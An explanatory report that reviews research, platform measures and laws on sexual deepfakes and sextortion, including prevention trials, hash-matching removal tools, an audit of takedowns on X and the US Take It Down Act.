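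Deepfake victims may be blamed less than people whose real images leak, because nobody can make the common accusation that they should not have taken the picture. They may therefore feel less shame and get more sympathy. The advantage may be small, because people find other reasons to blame victims. Attrill-Smith, Wesson and colleagues (2021) cite earlier research in which people blamed victims whether they had photographed themselves or been photographed secretly. A man in Flynn's study who had helped edit sexual images of a woman who sold pictures of herself online thought that if you don't want something out there, you shouldn't put it there.

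### Do deepfake victims describe less harm?

Some of the victims in Flynn's study played down the abuse. One called it a stupid joke that had gone too far. Two said it was not as bad as physical violence, and one of them said the comparison made her question whether the perpetrator was really a bad person. Flynn and colleagues suggest that this may have been a way of coping and keeping control. Another explanation is that the abuse did not affect some of these victims very much, and we cannot tell the two explanations apart from the interviews.

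The interviewers asked about impacts, but the article is about the forms of the abuse and the motives behind it, so it does not show how many of the 15 suffered anxiety, depression or lost friendships. A recruitment company invited the participants from its database, which probably reached some victims who would never answer an advert about abuse. This may explain why accounts of devastation are rarer here than in McGlynn's interviews, so the difference between the two studies is not evidence that fakes do less harm.

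Thorn's surveys allow a rough comparison of how victims respond to fake and real images. Of the 82 people in its deepfake survey who said someone had made a fake nude of them, 16% had only ignored it or were unsure what they had done. The share was the same among the sextortion victims Thorn surveyed, most of whom had faced threats over real images, so victims of fakes were apparently no more likely to ignore the abuse. But both surveys count blocking a user as a response, and someone can do that out of mild annoyance.

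### What other people think about the harm

In Thorn's deepfake survey, 84% of Americans aged 13 to 20 said that deepfake nudes harm the person shown. The other 16% said that they do not or that it depends. Those who saw harm most often mentioned the emotional effect on the victim (31%) and damage to reputation (30%). The most common reason for seeing no harm was that the picture is fake (28%).

The 84% figure measures young people's opinion of the abuse rather than the harm it does to victims. Few of the respondents had been victims, and people are poor at predicting their own reactions. In the same survey, 62% of those who had never been victims thought they would tell a parent or trusted adult if it happened to them, but only 34% of victims had done so. The question also did not mention real images, so someone who thought fakes were half as harmful as real pictures would still have answered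 "yes". Respondents may have given the answer that seemed most decent.

Opinions about the harm of fake images also vary with people's sympathies. Children of the Digital Age's *Sexual Deepfakes in Schools and the Challenges of Reporting Abuse* (2026) describes a Brazilian survey of 679 young people by the non-profit SaferNet Brasil, in which boys were more likely than girls to agree that fake sexual images are harmless or a joke. Of the 501 boys, 62 had made such an image, and none of the 91 girls had. The sample was not representative, but the harm a picture does to its victim does not depend on whether a boy or a girl is judging it.

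Experiments measure opinion more carefully by showing people the same case with one detail changed. In *'It's still abuse'*, Henry, Beard and Given (2026) gave written scenarios about AI-generated sexual images to 7,231 people in Australia, the United Kingdom and the United States. Respondents strongly condemned the practice, but they judged images of a partner more harshly than images of a celebrity, and images meant for distribution more harshly than images made for private use. Earlier experiments found the same leniency towards images of celebrities and images kept private, and also found that people were more lenient when the victim was male, according to an abstract on the website of Culture Reframed, a non-profit that campaigns about the effects of pornography.

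Gibbard and Fido (2023) report that participants blamed male victims more than female ones, and thought the male victims suffered less, in experiments on sharing intimate images without consent, on secret photographs taken up women's skirts or between people's legs, and on deepfakes. People therefore seem to apply similar stereotypes to real and fake images. But each type of abuse was studied in a separate experiment, so the results do not show whether people think a fake is less harmful than a real picture of the same person.

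Eaton and co-authors (2025) came closer to what a viewer of a deepfake sees by showing 1,925 adults in three countries computer-generated nude pictures of Black, East Asian and White women and men. They asked how much blame the victim and the perpetrator deserved and how much harm had been done. Every participant saw a generated image, so this experiment does not compare real and fake images either. None of these experiments gave people the same case and varied only whether the picture was real, though such an experiment would be inexpensive to run.

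Even that experiment would measure only judgements. These judgements matter because a victim whose friends, teachers and police think a fake is trivial is likely to get less support. But strangers may greatly overestimate or underestimate what a victim feels.

### The comparison that is missing

Umbach and colleagues could make the closest thing to a direct comparison using their ten-country survey, but they have not published one. They asked each victim which acts their most significant experience had involved and which harms had followed, and they offered everyone the same list of harms. Of all respondents, 8.0% said someone had altered an image to show them nude or in a sexual way, which implies roughly 1,100 of the 3,189 victims. The published harm figures combine all forms of the abuse, with 61.4% of victims suffering at least one harm and 33.4% suffering damage to their mental health.

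Splitting these figures by type of image would give only a rough first answer. Many victims had suffered several forms of abuse. Men were more likely than women to report an altered image (9.4% against 6.6%), but women victims were 1.69 times as likely as men to report damage to their mental health. The mix of men and women alone would therefore make altered images look slightly less harmful than shared ones. The altered-image category also includes crude photomontages, and victims ticked "mental health" on a list rather than completing a depression scale.

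The 2026 Australian survey by Cubitt and colleagues separated cases with and without AI, but it is too small to compare their harm well. It had only about 30 AI cases of non-consensual sharing and 90 others, so researchers could reliably detect a difference in average depression only if it were about 0.6 standard deviations or more. That would be a large gap between two groups who have both suffered abuse.

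A proper study would compare four groups of people: those abused with real images only, with fakes only, with both and with neither. All would complete the same standard questionnaires on depression, anxiety and post-traumatic stress. Researchers would also need to record whether anyone shared the image, whether viewers believed it, how long the abuse lasted, who did it and what other abuse the person had suffered. Otherwise, a difference in harm between real and fake images might only reflect that one kind spreads further or more often comes from a violent partner. Ideally, the study would also follow participants over time.

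Such a study would need to be large, especially to support a claim that the two are equally harmful, because a small sample can miss a real difference. To show that average symptoms in the two groups differ by less than 0.2 standard deviations, usually considered a small gap, researchers would need about 430 victims in each group. If 6% of young people have been victims of a sexual deepfake, as in Thorn's survey, researchers would have to question more than 7,000 to find 430 deepfake victims, and more still if they excluded those who also have real images in circulation. The results would apply only to victims who know about the fake. Those who never learn of it cannot feel humiliated or afraid, but others may still treat them differently because of it.

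### Images of people who do not exist

Generative tools can also make sexual images of wholly invented people, which Döring and Le (2026) distinguish from deepfakes of real individuals. Nobody in such a picture can suffer exposure, harassment or fear. Any harm would fall on viewers, on the police who have to work out whether a child in a picture is real, or on people whose photographs helped to train the tool.

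A deepfake that puts a woman's face on a performer's body without either person's consent has two victims. ISD's *Nonconsensual AI deepfakes are hurting adult content creators* (2026) describes physical and psychological harm to these performers but does not measure it. In *Judgements of Deepfake Sexual Abuse Victims Differ*, an experiment with 321 people, participants thought it equally criminal to use someone's face or someone's body, but their views on blame and expected harm varied with the description of the victim.

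## What prevents the abuse?

Researchers have run few randomised trials of ways to prevent image-based sexual abuse, and these found modest gains. In Spain, a 40-minute lesson made pupils less likely to respond sexually when adults approached them online. In Japan, a short warning on a chat app reduced grooming incidents among women for up to 12 weeks but had no clear effect on men. No randomised trial appears to have shown that a school programme reduces the number of pupils who become victims.

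A randomised trial assigns people to groups by chance, so a later difference between the groups probably comes from the measure being tested. A before-and-after comparison is weaker, because anything else that changed at the same time could explain the result. For several common measures, the only support is expert argument or a company's announcement.

| Measure | Evidence | Result |
|---|---|---|
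| Short school lesson on grooming | Randomised trial | Fewer sexual responses to adults over six months |
| Warnings to high-risk users of a chat app | Randomised trial | Fewer recorded incidents among women, no clear change among men |
| Limits on a chatbot that edits photographs | Before and after | Requests to undress people fell by about 90% |
| Allowing pictures in private messages | Before and after | Sextortion reports on the platform rose |
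| Arrests of sextortion offenders | Before and after | Reports kept rising |
| "Don't send nudes" messages | Expert argument | Unknown |
| Awareness films and guides | No test of effect | Unknown |
| Blurring nude pictures, warnings about strangers | Company announcements, criticism from a regulator | Unknown |

### School lessons

The best evidence on lessons comes from five schools in the Spanish province of Bizkaia. *A Preventive Intervention to Reduce Risk of Online Grooming Among Adolescents* (Calvete, Orue and Gámez-Guadix, 2022) reports a trial with pupils aged 11 to 17. Each class was randomly split, and 397 pupils took a lesson on grooming while 459 took one on coping with online bullying. All worked alone on classroom computers. The grooming group watched a film about a man in his thirties who deceives a 14-year-old girl, and wrote what they would say to someone in a similar situation.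 They also listed the risks of grooming and sexting, and planned what to do if an adult sent them sexual material.

Before the lesson, and three and six months after it, the pupils reported how often adults had made sexual requests online and how often they had responded, for example by talking about sex. In each survey, 13% to 15% had received a request and 6% to 7% had responded. In the bullying group, pupils responded more at times when they received more requests. This link almost disappeared in the grooming group, where the slope was 0.07, compared with 0.23 in the bullying group. Chance would produce a difference that large less than 2% of the time. The slopes cannot be converted into a number of pupils protected because they are based on transformed scores.

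The result calls for caution because only about 55 to 60 pupils in each survey said they had responded to an adult, so a few answers could change it. Calvete and colleagues registered the trial to test the bullying lesson and added the grooming analysis as a secondary question. Pupils who have just learned that responding is dangerous may also be less willing to admit doing so. Knowledge of grooming improved too, but part of that gain had faded by six months.

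Other features of the trial could have hidden part of the benefit. Classmates in different groups could talk about their lessons. The comparison group's lesson on bullying also taught that people can change. *Effects of a Brief Preventive Intervention in Cyberbullying and Grooming in Adolescents*, by Calvete, Cortazar and colleagues, had already combined that idea with a self-affirmation exercise in a one-hour lesson, which weakened the link between receiving requests and responding to them. The comparison group in the later trial may therefore have had some protection of its own. Randomising whole schools prevents classmates from sharing lessons across groups. *Growing up without violence (GWV)* did this with 60 Brazilian schools in a trial of a programme against sexual abuse and exploitation in general.

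Results from other school programmes are mixed. *Safety.Net*, a pilot study of a course on several internet risks, compared 120 adolescents who took the course with 45 who did not. It found a small effect on online grooming, but no significant effect on sexting or on being bullied online. The groups had differed slightly on grooming before the course began, which makes the grooming result harder to trust. *School prevention of non-consensual sexting among middle adolescents*, a Greek study by Touloupis, reports that an adapted cyberbullying prevention programme was effective against non-consensual sexting. That outcome is closer to the abuse itself than any in the Spanish trial, but Touloupis describes the findings as preliminary.

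### Why so few trials measure victimisation

Many researchers measure what pupils know or intend, but a child who scores well on these measures can still have a classmate who makes a fake nude of them. Mansor, Ahmad and colleagues (2023), in *Effectiveness of a Theory-Based Digital Animated Video Intervention*, ran a randomised trial that aimed to reduce Malaysian diploma students' intention and willingness to sext. *Effect of a digital sexual violence prevention education program*, a South Korean study of fifth-graders without random assignment, measured knowledge, self-protection and digital citizenship.

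Cost is one likely reason. Suppose 3% of pupils become victims of non-consensual sharing in a year, as in the survey of Spanish students by Gassó and colleagues, and a lesson prevents a third of those cases. In a trial the size of the one in Bizkaia, about 13 pupils would become victims in the group without the lesson and nine in the group with it, a difference that could easily arise by chance. Researchers would need about 3,800 pupils in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the effect, and more if they randomised whole schools.

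Lessons on grooming also concentrate on adult strangers, although the people who share images without consent are mostly other teenagers. Jones and colleagues point out that much current prevention work warns about people teenagers meet online. They cite evidence that sex and relationships programmes can reduce sexual abuse, and suggest teaching adolescents that repeatedly pressuring someone for pictures is a form of harassment. A trial of such a lesson should ask pupils whether they have pressured anyone for pictures or passed one on, as well as whether anyone has done this to them.

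### Does "don't send nudes" help?

A common message to teenagers is simply not to send sexual pictures. Critics argue that this puts responsibility on the person in the picture and leaves out the person who forwards it. In their blog post *A legacy of fear-based messaging*, Setty and Hunt compare this message with the 1980s "Just Say No" campaign against drugs, which they say had minimal impact. They believe frightening messages increase stigma and leave young people without the skills to handle real situations, and recommend open conversations about consent and trust.

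According to the argument that such messages deepen shame, adults tell a girl that sending a picture is foolish, she sends one to her boyfriend, and he shows it to his friends. She then blames herself and expects adults to blame her too, so she tells nobody. Meta, which owns Instagram, accepts part of this argument. Its advice to parents, *Talking to your teens about (not) sharing intimate images* (2024), warns that talking only about the dangers can backfire, because it tells those who share pictures without consent that they have done nothing wrong. Other teenagers may then be more likely to blame the victim.

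Each step is plausible, and earlier research on why victims stay silent supports the last one. But no one has shown that the message causes the shame. *Beyond 'just say no'* (Setty and Hunt, 2026) reviewed critical literature and the views of people who work in the field, and did not compare pupils who heard different messages. Outrage Magazine's headline, *Simply telling teenagers 'just don't send nudes' does not work*, is therefore stronger than the evidence.

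The Spanish trial gives some support to teaching about risk, since its lesson asked pupils to write down the dangers of sexting and made them less responsive to adults. But the lesson also asked them to sympathise with victims and gave them ways to cope, and the trial did not measure shame. A warning could reduce the number of pictures that teenagers send but make things worse for those who still send one.

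Reassuring messages may also have drawbacks. When Internet Matters tested prevention messages on panels of children, some of the younger groups thought that calling a shared picture "not the end of the world" played down a serious incident. Every girls' panel also described pressure to send pictures, which a message aimed only at the sender does nothing to reduce.

Comparing the two approaches would be cheap. Researchers could randomly give some classes the usual "don't send nudes" warning and others a lesson on consent, then ask all the pupils how much they would blame a victim, whether they would tell an adult, and whether they had sent or forwarded a nude picture. Whatever the result, the warning cannot protect anyone against secret filming or nudify tools.

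### Awareness campaigns

NCMEC released No Escape Room, an interactive film about financial sextortion, in 2024. The viewer makes decisions for a teenager targeted by a blackmailer and sees how quickly the situation can get worse. NCMEC (2026) added a discussion guide for parents in English and Spanish that September, with conversation starters and a card that children can use to ask an adult for help. The announcement of the guide included no evidence that the film changes what teenagers do.

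The number of reports cannot show whether the film works. Daily reports of financial sextortion rose by 37% in 2025, the first full year after the film's release, but offenders may have become more active, and the law on reporting had changed. A successful campaign might even increase reports, because more victims would recognise the crime and ask for help. NCMEC could learn more by showing the film in randomly chosen schools and later asking pupils there and in other schools whether anyone had tried to blackmail them and what they did.

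### Limits on strangers, warnings and blurred pictures

Platforms can interrupt sextortion earlier than schools can. WeProtect Global Alliance's *Latest developments on tackling financial sexual extortion* describes changes that two companies made in 2024. Snapchat expanded the warnings it shows teenagers when they receive messages from unknown users, from accounts that others have blocked or reported, or from places where they have no other contacts. Meta began testing an Instagram feature that blurs pictures in messages if they are likely to contain nudity and encourages the user to block or report the sender.

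A warning about an unexpected location could expose a man in Lagos who claims to live in the next town, unless he has hidden his location. Blurring nude pictures can help because blackmailers often send one first to encourage the boy to send one back, according to The Pointer's *An 18,000% increase* (2025).

Offenders may be able to get around default limits on who can message a teenager, such as those in Instagram's teen accounts. Ayomide, a Nigerian blackmailer, wrote to boys who had followed him back, so a setting that allows messages from accounts the teenager follows would have let him through. These limits also don't protect victims who know the offender offline. Private messages are still the right place to look for solutions, because 86% of the teenage victims in a Canadian survey, Leger's *Online Sexual Abuse Among Canadian Teens*, were harmed in private messaging spaces.

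Critics say companies are doing too little. Xinhua reports that Australia's eSafety Commissioner found "significant gaps" in how platforms respond, including a lack of clear ways for users to report sextortion. Blackmailers tend to reuse wording that software can recognise, but many companies have declined to close the gaps in their use of such software, according to AdNews' *eSafety Commissioner* (2026). The investigation behind Associated Press' *As teen sextortion surges* (2026) concluded that recent changes by technology companies had not stopped the rise in teen sextortion, and that some had made young people more vulnerable. But the continued rise is weak evidence against the features companies added, because reports might have increased even faster without them.

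### TikTok's decision to allow pictures in messages

In 2025 TikTok began to let users exchange pictures in direct messages. Reports of financial sextortion on the platform then "skyrocketed", according to an AP story in the Daily Sitka Sentinel that draws on data from Cybertip.ca, Canada's national hotline. This resembles a natural experiment, in which a change made for other reasons shows the effect of varying one condition. The new feature could plausibly explain the rise, because a blackmailer who finds a boy on TikTok no longer has to persuade him to move to another app before asking for a picture.

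The comparison would be more convincing with three further pieces of information. One is the number of reports before and after the change, because growth from a small base can sound enormous. Cybertip.ca recorded more than 2,600 reports of sextortion on all platforms between September 2023 and August 2024. If TikTok had accounted for 20 of them and then for 200, its reports would have risen tenfold, but the national total would have risen by only about 7%. (The figures of 20 and 200 are invented.)

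It would also help to know how reports about other platforms changed over the same months. If reports about Instagram and Snapchat fell as those about TikTok rose, offenders may have changed platforms without finding more victims. If reports rose everywhere, TikTok's change may have contributed little to the increase. Canadian figures can also change a good deal in a single year. Police recorded 16,905 incidents of online child sexual exploitation in 2024, 16% fewer than in 2023, even though the rate had risen by 347% over a decade (Global News, 2026).

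Finally, TikTok's share of reports may already have been growing. Jacques Marcoux of the Canadian Centre for Child Protection, which runs Cybertip.ca, told CTV News that online luring happened mainly on Snapchat and Instagram, but increasingly on TikTok and Telegram. The Canadian data still give good reason to suspect that allowing pictures in messages helps blackmailers. TikTok could test this by switching the feature off for a random group of teenage accounts. The company told AP that it reminds users to share pictures only with people they trust.

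### End-to-end encryption

NCMEC says that the spread of end-to-end encryption, which hides messages from the platforms, made abuse harder to detect and contributed to a 19% fall in reports in 2024. Reports fell by 43% that year, and the 19% is probably what remains after allowing for bundling. NCMEC has not said how much of the 19% is due to encryption. The timing fits its explanation, because Meta, which files more reports than any other company, finished making encryption the default on Facebook Messenger in 2024.

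Losing reports matters because almost all of them depend on someone other than the victim noticing the abuse. Offenders seem to understand this, since they often move children to private or encrypted chats soon after first contact.

Supporters of encryption argue that it makes people safer because it protects everyone's private messages, including the intimate pictures that couples willingly send each other, from hackers, dishonest employees and governments. A company that can read messages to look for abuse can also be forced to read them for other purposes, or lose them in a data breach. Meta says it waited to encrypt Messenger until it had safety features that work in encrypted chats. A boy who is being blackmailed can still report the messages himself, because he can read them.

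The evidence does not show that encryption has increased the amount of abuse. A fall in reports shows that companies saw less abuse, and reports of financial sextortion rose in the same year, partly because of the REPORT Act. Leaving messages unencrypted does not prevent the crime by itself. TikTok told AP that its messages are less attractive to offenders because they lack end-to-end encryption, but reports about TikTok rose after it allowed pictures in messages.

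AP also describes Telegram and iMessage as encrypted services that report very little abuse, although they were among the platforms where Australian children most often received threats. But ordinary Telegram chats are not end-to-end encrypted, so encryption cannot be the main reason Telegram reports so little. Reporting depends on how much a company looks for abuse as well as on whether it can see messages.

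The dispute therefore depends partly on values. People who think scanning rescues many children will accept a greater loss of privacy than people who think most reports concern old pictures and achieve nothing. Police could help by publishing how many children they find through reports from scanned private messages.

### Warning messages

The largest randomised trial of a preventive measure on a platform took place on Pigg Party, a Japanese app where people chat through cartoon avatars and about two-thirds of users are teenagers. *Reducing sexual predation and victimization through warnings and awareness among high-risk users* (Takano, Nishiguchi and Toriumi, 2025) reports the results for more than 24,000 people. The company used software to predict which users were about to break its rules on grooming or be targeted by such behaviour. Every day between February and June 2022, it selected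 up to 200 of the highest-risk users in each of two random groups and sent a message to those in one group only.

The message told users that their behaviour resembled that of people who had got into trouble before. It reminded them not to exchange contact details, arrange to meet or send pictures of themselves. The company kept it mild because the software could not tell offenders from victims. A child manipulated into sending a photograph, for example, would also have broken the rules.

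Among women who received the message, recorded violations were 22% lower than in the comparison group during the first two weeks and 11% to 16% lower over the next ten. These women also suffered fewer violations by others. In the public chat rooms, the reduction was about 11% in the first month. In direct messages it was 26% but lasted only two weeks, perhaps because it is harder to drop a friend than to leave a room. The women also used the app slightly less at night, when most violations happen.

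Men's behaviour did not change significantly. Since most sexual offenders are men, the message probably worked mainly by making potential victims more careful, not by deterring offenders. The trial is still the best evidence that a simple measure can reduce victimisation, but the researchers counted only the violations that moderators caught, and inferred users' gender from their avatars. The violations included asking for personal details and making sexual remarks, so the trial does not show how many cases of image-based abuse the message prevented. Takano works for CyberAgent, the company that developed the risk software with the university researchers.

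Repeating the message helped less. Women who received it twice broke the rules less often for four weeks, but a third message had no detectable effect. People may get used to warnings, or those who receive several may be the hardest to influence. A firmer message, aimed only at likely offenders, might do more. Takano and colleagues cite research in which people with long criminal records offended less after police visited them at home. Users who received the message used the app as often as the others, which shows that platforms can test safety features properly without driving users away.

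### What have arrests done?

US authorities have made more arrests, but reports have kept rising. According to a Justice Department statement described in allAfrica's *Nigeria* (2026), dozens of men in Nigeria and Ivory Coast have faced arrest or prosecution over sextortion and money laundering. The department linked 13 offenders directly to cases in which American children died. The networks had targeted thousands of people in North America and Europe.

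Dozens of arrests are few compared with the size of the crime. The group led by the Ogoshi brothers targeted more than 100 people besides Jordan DeMay. If that were typical, the 50,000 reports of financial sextortion in 2025 would imply about 500 groups, and probably more, since many victims never report. Most cases go unsolved, according to FRONTLINE, so a would-be offender in Lagos who hears about a long sentence in an American court may reasonably expect to avoid one.

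Arrests stop the people arrested, and reports might have grown faster without them, so this evidence doesn't show that arrests are useless. A better test would compare reports linked to a network or its city, in the months after police break up the network, with reports linked to other places over the same period.

### Limits on nudify tools and image models

Restrictions on image tools can work when a single company controls access. In the clearest example, requests to change women's clothes or appearance fell by 90% after xAI restricted Grok's picture editing, though fading publicity may explain part of the fall and Grok went on producing some of these pictures.

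It is harder to tell how many of those users moved to other tools. The only count of visits to nudify sites over time ended in October 2025, before the Grok episode. Regular users probably found a separate site, but casual ones may not have bothered.

After a large sharing site banned downloadable AI models of real people, about 5,000 of them reappeared elsewhere. Researchers had counted 34,000 models tagged "Celebrity" on the site, so most may not have returned to public view. However, copies that people had already saved will keep working, and nobody can count the ones that users exchange privately.

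People who make these images in online communities seem especially hard to deter. According to the University of Florida, Kevin Butler's team began collecting forum posts in June 2025, soon after the TAKE IT DOWN Act made publishing such images a crime in the United States. Many users knew the rules but were not worried about them, and people kept posting pictures on one anonymous message board. Users also shared models and tutorials through private messaging apps. The researchers had no posts from before the law, so they cannot say whether it reduced the number of pictures.

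Butler and his colleagues suggest that moderators concentrate on the experienced users who teach newcomers, and that sites hosting AI models ban those used for sexual deepfakes. After a ban, researchers could measure how many people stop downloading these models and how many find them elsewhere.

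## Do removal tools and laws reduce the harm?

Most images that victims report to removal services are taken down. Tougher laws have led to many arrests in South Korea and a few prosecutions in the United States. Nobody appears to have shown that either approach helps victims recover or reduces the number of people abused. On three websites where people share sexual deepfakes, activity grew after the US Congress made publishing them a crime.

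### How hash matching works for a victim

A victim who still has the image can ask platforms to block it without showing it to the removal service. With Take It Down, which NCMEC opened in December 2022, the victim selects the image on their own phone or computer. Software on the device converts it into a hash, a string of characters that identifies the image, and sends only the hash to NCMEC. Participating companies compare these hashes with images on their own services and can review and remove any matches. StopNCII, run by the British charity SWGfL, does the same for adults.

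PDQ, a widely used method that Meta published, uses fingerprints to recognise copies of a picture. It shrinks the picture to a small grey square, measures its patterns of light and dark, and reduces them to 256 ones and zeros. Resizing the picture changes only a few of these digits, whereas two unrelated pictures differ in about 128, as two series of 256 coin tosses would. Platforms commonly treat two pictures as a match if 31 or fewer digits differ. If the digits behaved like coin tosses, 31 would be 12 standard deviations below 128, so an accidental match would be almost impossible.

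Children who use Report Remove, a British service, send the image itself or a link to it. An analyst at the Internet Watch Foundation checks whether the image is illegal and, if it is, adds its hash to the foundation's list.

| | Take It Down | StopNCII | Report Remove |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who can use it | anyone shown in an image from before they were 18 | adults | under-18s in the UK |
| What the victim sends | a hash | a hash | the image or a link |
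| Who looks at the image | the platform, after a match | the platform, after a match | an analyst, before sharing the hash |
| Use | over 166,000 hashes in 2024 | 2 million images by November 2025 | 1,894 reports by children in 2025 |

The figures in the last row come from the Integrity Institute's *Integrity Case Study*, the UK Safer Internet Centre's *StopNCII.org Being Used to Protect 2,000,000 Images Online* and Newswav's *Record number of children reporting online sextortion in UK, data reveals*. They measure how much the tools are used, which doesn't show how well they work. A hash on the list may have blocked many uploads, or none because nobody tried to post the image.

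### Where hash matching fails

Hash matching recognises copies of a known picture, but Li, Zhang and colleagues (2024) point out in *Reporting Non-Consensual Intimate Media* that users can edit an image and upload it again without setting off the filter. A match allows up to 31 of the hash's 256 digits to differ, and mirroring or heavy cropping changes far more. Platforms could accept looser matches, but they would then flag more innocent pictures.

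New fakes are a bigger problem for hash-based blocking, because someone with a nudify tool and a holiday photograph can make another picture within a minute, and its hash will not match the last one. Blocking the first fake therefore does little to stop a determined abuser.

Victims also need the file. NCMEC tells users to submit images from the device that took them, and not to download sexual images to submit them. This works for a boy who photographed himself for a blackmailer, but it is much less useful to a girl whose classmate made a fake of her, or to someone whose flatmate secretly filmed them, because the picture was never on their phone.

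Only companies that join a removal service check its list of hashes, and the sites that exist to share such images have little reason to join. NCMEC also warns that its hashes do not work on encrypted platforms, so a blackmailer can still send a picture to the victim's friends in an encrypted chat.

### How many images come down?

Staff at Britain's Revenge Porn Helpline, which SWGfL also runs, ask websites to remove images rather than relying on hashes. SWGfL's *Revenge Porn Helpline Annual Report 2025* states that the helpline reported 450,000 images between 2015 and 2025 and that 90% were removed. In 2025, it reported over 20,800 images and more than 94% were removed, according to SWGfL's *Revenge Porn Helpline Handles Record Number of Cases in 2025*.

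These rates are high, but they are rates for images, not victims. If a victim had ten images online and each had a 94% chance of removal, independently of the others, the chance of all ten coming down would be only 54%. The failures probably cluster on a few sites that ignore requests, so some victims get every image removed and others have images that never come down. The rates also don't show how many images reappeared later.

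The speed of removal also matters, because most people who see a post see it early. In 2024, platforms took about three days on average to remove material after NCMEC notified them, according to the Integrity Institute.

### The audit of X

Li and colleagues tested whether X responds differently to two kinds of complaint about the same pictures. They generated nude images of five fictional women and used facial recognition and reverse image searches to check that none resembled a real person. Ten new accounts posted each picture once, for a total of 50 posts. The researchers then complained to X in the women's names, reporting 25 posts through X's form for non-consensual nudity. They reported the other 25 as copyright infringement under the Digital Millennium Copyright Act, a US law that requires websites to remove infringing material promptly.

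X removed all 25 images in the copyright group within 25 hours (about 20 hours on average) and temporarily suspended the accounts that had posted them. In three weeks it removed none of the images in the nudity group and took no action against the accounts that had posted those images.

The gap between nudity and copyright complaints is too large to be due to chance. None of the 25 nudity complaints led to a removal, but the true removal rate could still have been as high as about one in eight. Each picture had only about eight views, and X may act faster on images that spread. X also required official identification for nudity complaints but not for copyright complaints, which may explain part of the gap.

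Victims can rarely use copyright law instead. The copyright in a photograph belongs to whoever took it, so someone filmed by a partner usually has no claim. X also passes the complainant's name and contact details to the person who posted the image, which could be dangerous for a woman hiding from a former husband. In a second paper, *A Law of One's Own*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2024) argue that copyright law is ineffective for intimate images because Congress designed it for a different purpose. In a pilot test for the audit, a complaint about one post left an identical picture online, even when the same account had posted both.

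X's procedure has since changed, and its *US Take It Down Act* describes a separate form, usable without an X account, for reporting intimate images under the new US law. Nobody appears to have repeated the audit to find out whether X acts on these reports. In *What does it take to get non-consensual nudity removed online* (2026), Hindi, who led the audit, expects legal pressure to work but says that victims will still have to search for their own images, report them, and start again when the images reappear. Fontana and colleagues summarise interviews in which victims described platforms' reporting processes as opaque and hostile.

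### The US Take It Down Act

The Take It Down Act, which President Trump signed on 19 May 2025, makes it a federal crime to knowingly publish an intimate image of an identifiable person without consent. (The Act is separate from NCMEC's service of the same name.) The law covers both real images and "digital forgeries", its term for sexual deepfakes. According to Beck's *Fake Images and Real Victims*, the maximum sentence is two years in prison if the victim is an adult and three if the victim is a minor. When the victim is an adult, prosecutors must also show that the publisher intended harm or caused it. The Act also covers threats to publish, but making a fake of an adult without publishing it or threatening to publish it does not break this law.

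Every US state already had some protection against non-consensual sharing of intimate images before the federal TAKE IT DOWN Act, according to *Congress's Attempt to Criminalize Nonconsensual Intimate Imagery* (2025), an article from NAAG, the association of state attorneys general. The Act's bigger change was a duty on platforms, which took effect on 19 May 2026. Websites and apps that host users' content must offer a way to request removal, take the image down within 48 hours of a valid request, and make reasonable efforts to find identical copies. Platforms that fail to comply risk a civil penalty of $53,088 per violation, according to the FTC's *TAKE IT DOWN Act enforcement starts now* (2026). The FTC, the US consumer protection agency, also opened a website for complaints about platforms.

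Most large platforms met the law's first requirement, to give victims a way to report images. For *Tech platforms are now required by US law to remove deepfake nudes*, Indicator journalists checked 16 platforms in the week before the deadline and found a way to report such images on all except Apple's App Store. Some forms were hard to find, and a few did not mention deepfakes. The journalists did not test whether the platforms removed anything. Victims also can't report pictures they cannot see, such as those in private groups.

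### Does the law invite false takedowns?

Critics object that the Act gives platforms a reason to remove almost anything reported to them. A platform may owe $53,088 for wrongly leaving an image up, but is immune from legal claims if it wrongly removes a post in good faith. If a company thinks there is a 1% chance both that a request is valid and that the FTC would penalise it for refusing, the expected penalty is about $530. That is probably more than the post is worth to the company or than a careful check would cost.

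Riana Pfefferkorn, a policy researcher at Stanford University, told Indicator that the result is a "shoot first, ask questions never" approach. She fears that people will file false reports against trans people, sex workers who publish their own images, and political speech. She also expects the government to treat platforms close to it more leniently than others. Trump gave critics' concerns some support when he told Congress that he would use the bill for himself.

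Supporters can reply that X's response to copyright complaints shows why penalties are necessary. But a system that removes images within a day on a stranger's word will remove them just as readily when the complaint is false. Li and colleagues filed their copyright complaints in the names of women who did not exist, and X removed all 25 pictures.

It is unknown how often false takedowns happen under the new Act. Techdirt's *Hey Platforms* asks companies to include takedown requests made under the Act in their transparency reports. The most useful figures would be how many requests a platform refused and how many removals it later reversed.

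### Enforcement in the United States

The FTC began by sending warnings in May 2026 to 12 nudify websites that it alleged had no process for removing images, according to JURIST's *US Federal Trade Commission warns 12 ‘nudify’ websites* (2026). In June the Justice Department seized two domains that published fakes of famous women, after a tip from the Italian authorities, and French police arrested a man they suspected of helping to run the sites. In September the Manhattan district attorney announced the seizure of 12 more sites. These had shown the likenesses of 1,200 people, according to Cole's *New York Seizes 12 Celebrity Deepfake Websites* (2026).

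By July 2026 prosecutors had charged at least three people under the Take It Down Act. Police arrested two of them in May for allegedly posting fakes that drew millions of views. One of the two, a 20-year-old, was accused of publishing albums that showed at least 50 women and girls, some of whom he seems to have known. The third, an Ohio man, was the first person convicted under the Act. He had harassed former girlfriends and their families with real and AI-generated images, and had made sexual images of boys from his community. 404 Media's *First 'Take It Down Act' Sentencing Puts Man Behind Bars* reports that he received 15 years in prison in September. He was also convicted of cyberstalking and of producing obscene images of children. The Act can account for at most two of the 15 years, because his conviction under it was for fakes of adults.

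Three defendants are few compared with the hundreds of thousands of requests X users made in one winter to undress or alter images of women. Experts told Michigan Public's *Law enforcement is trying to combat abusive AI* (2026) that such cases are increasingly difficult to prosecute. Beck doubts the Act will do much about the former boyfriend or classmate who makes a single fake, because the first cases involved prolific or persistent offenders.

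### How British and South Korean law differ

Unlike US federal law, English law now covers making a sexual deepfake as well as sharing it. South Korea also punishes people who only watch them.

| Sexual deepfakes of adults | US federal law | England and Wales | South Korea |
|---|---|---|---|
| Making | no specific offence | offence since early 2026 | up to 7 years |
| Sharing | up to 2 years | up to 2 years | up to 7 years |
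| Possessing or viewing | no offence | no offence | up to 3 years |

In 2021 Parliament extended the 2015 English offence to cover threats to share images, and since January 2024 sharing an intimate image without consent has been a crime whatever the motive. The new offence covers fakes, and because it counts as a sexual offence, victims have a right to lifelong anonymity. This removes one reason not to go to court, since newspapers could name victims of the older offence and describe the pictures.

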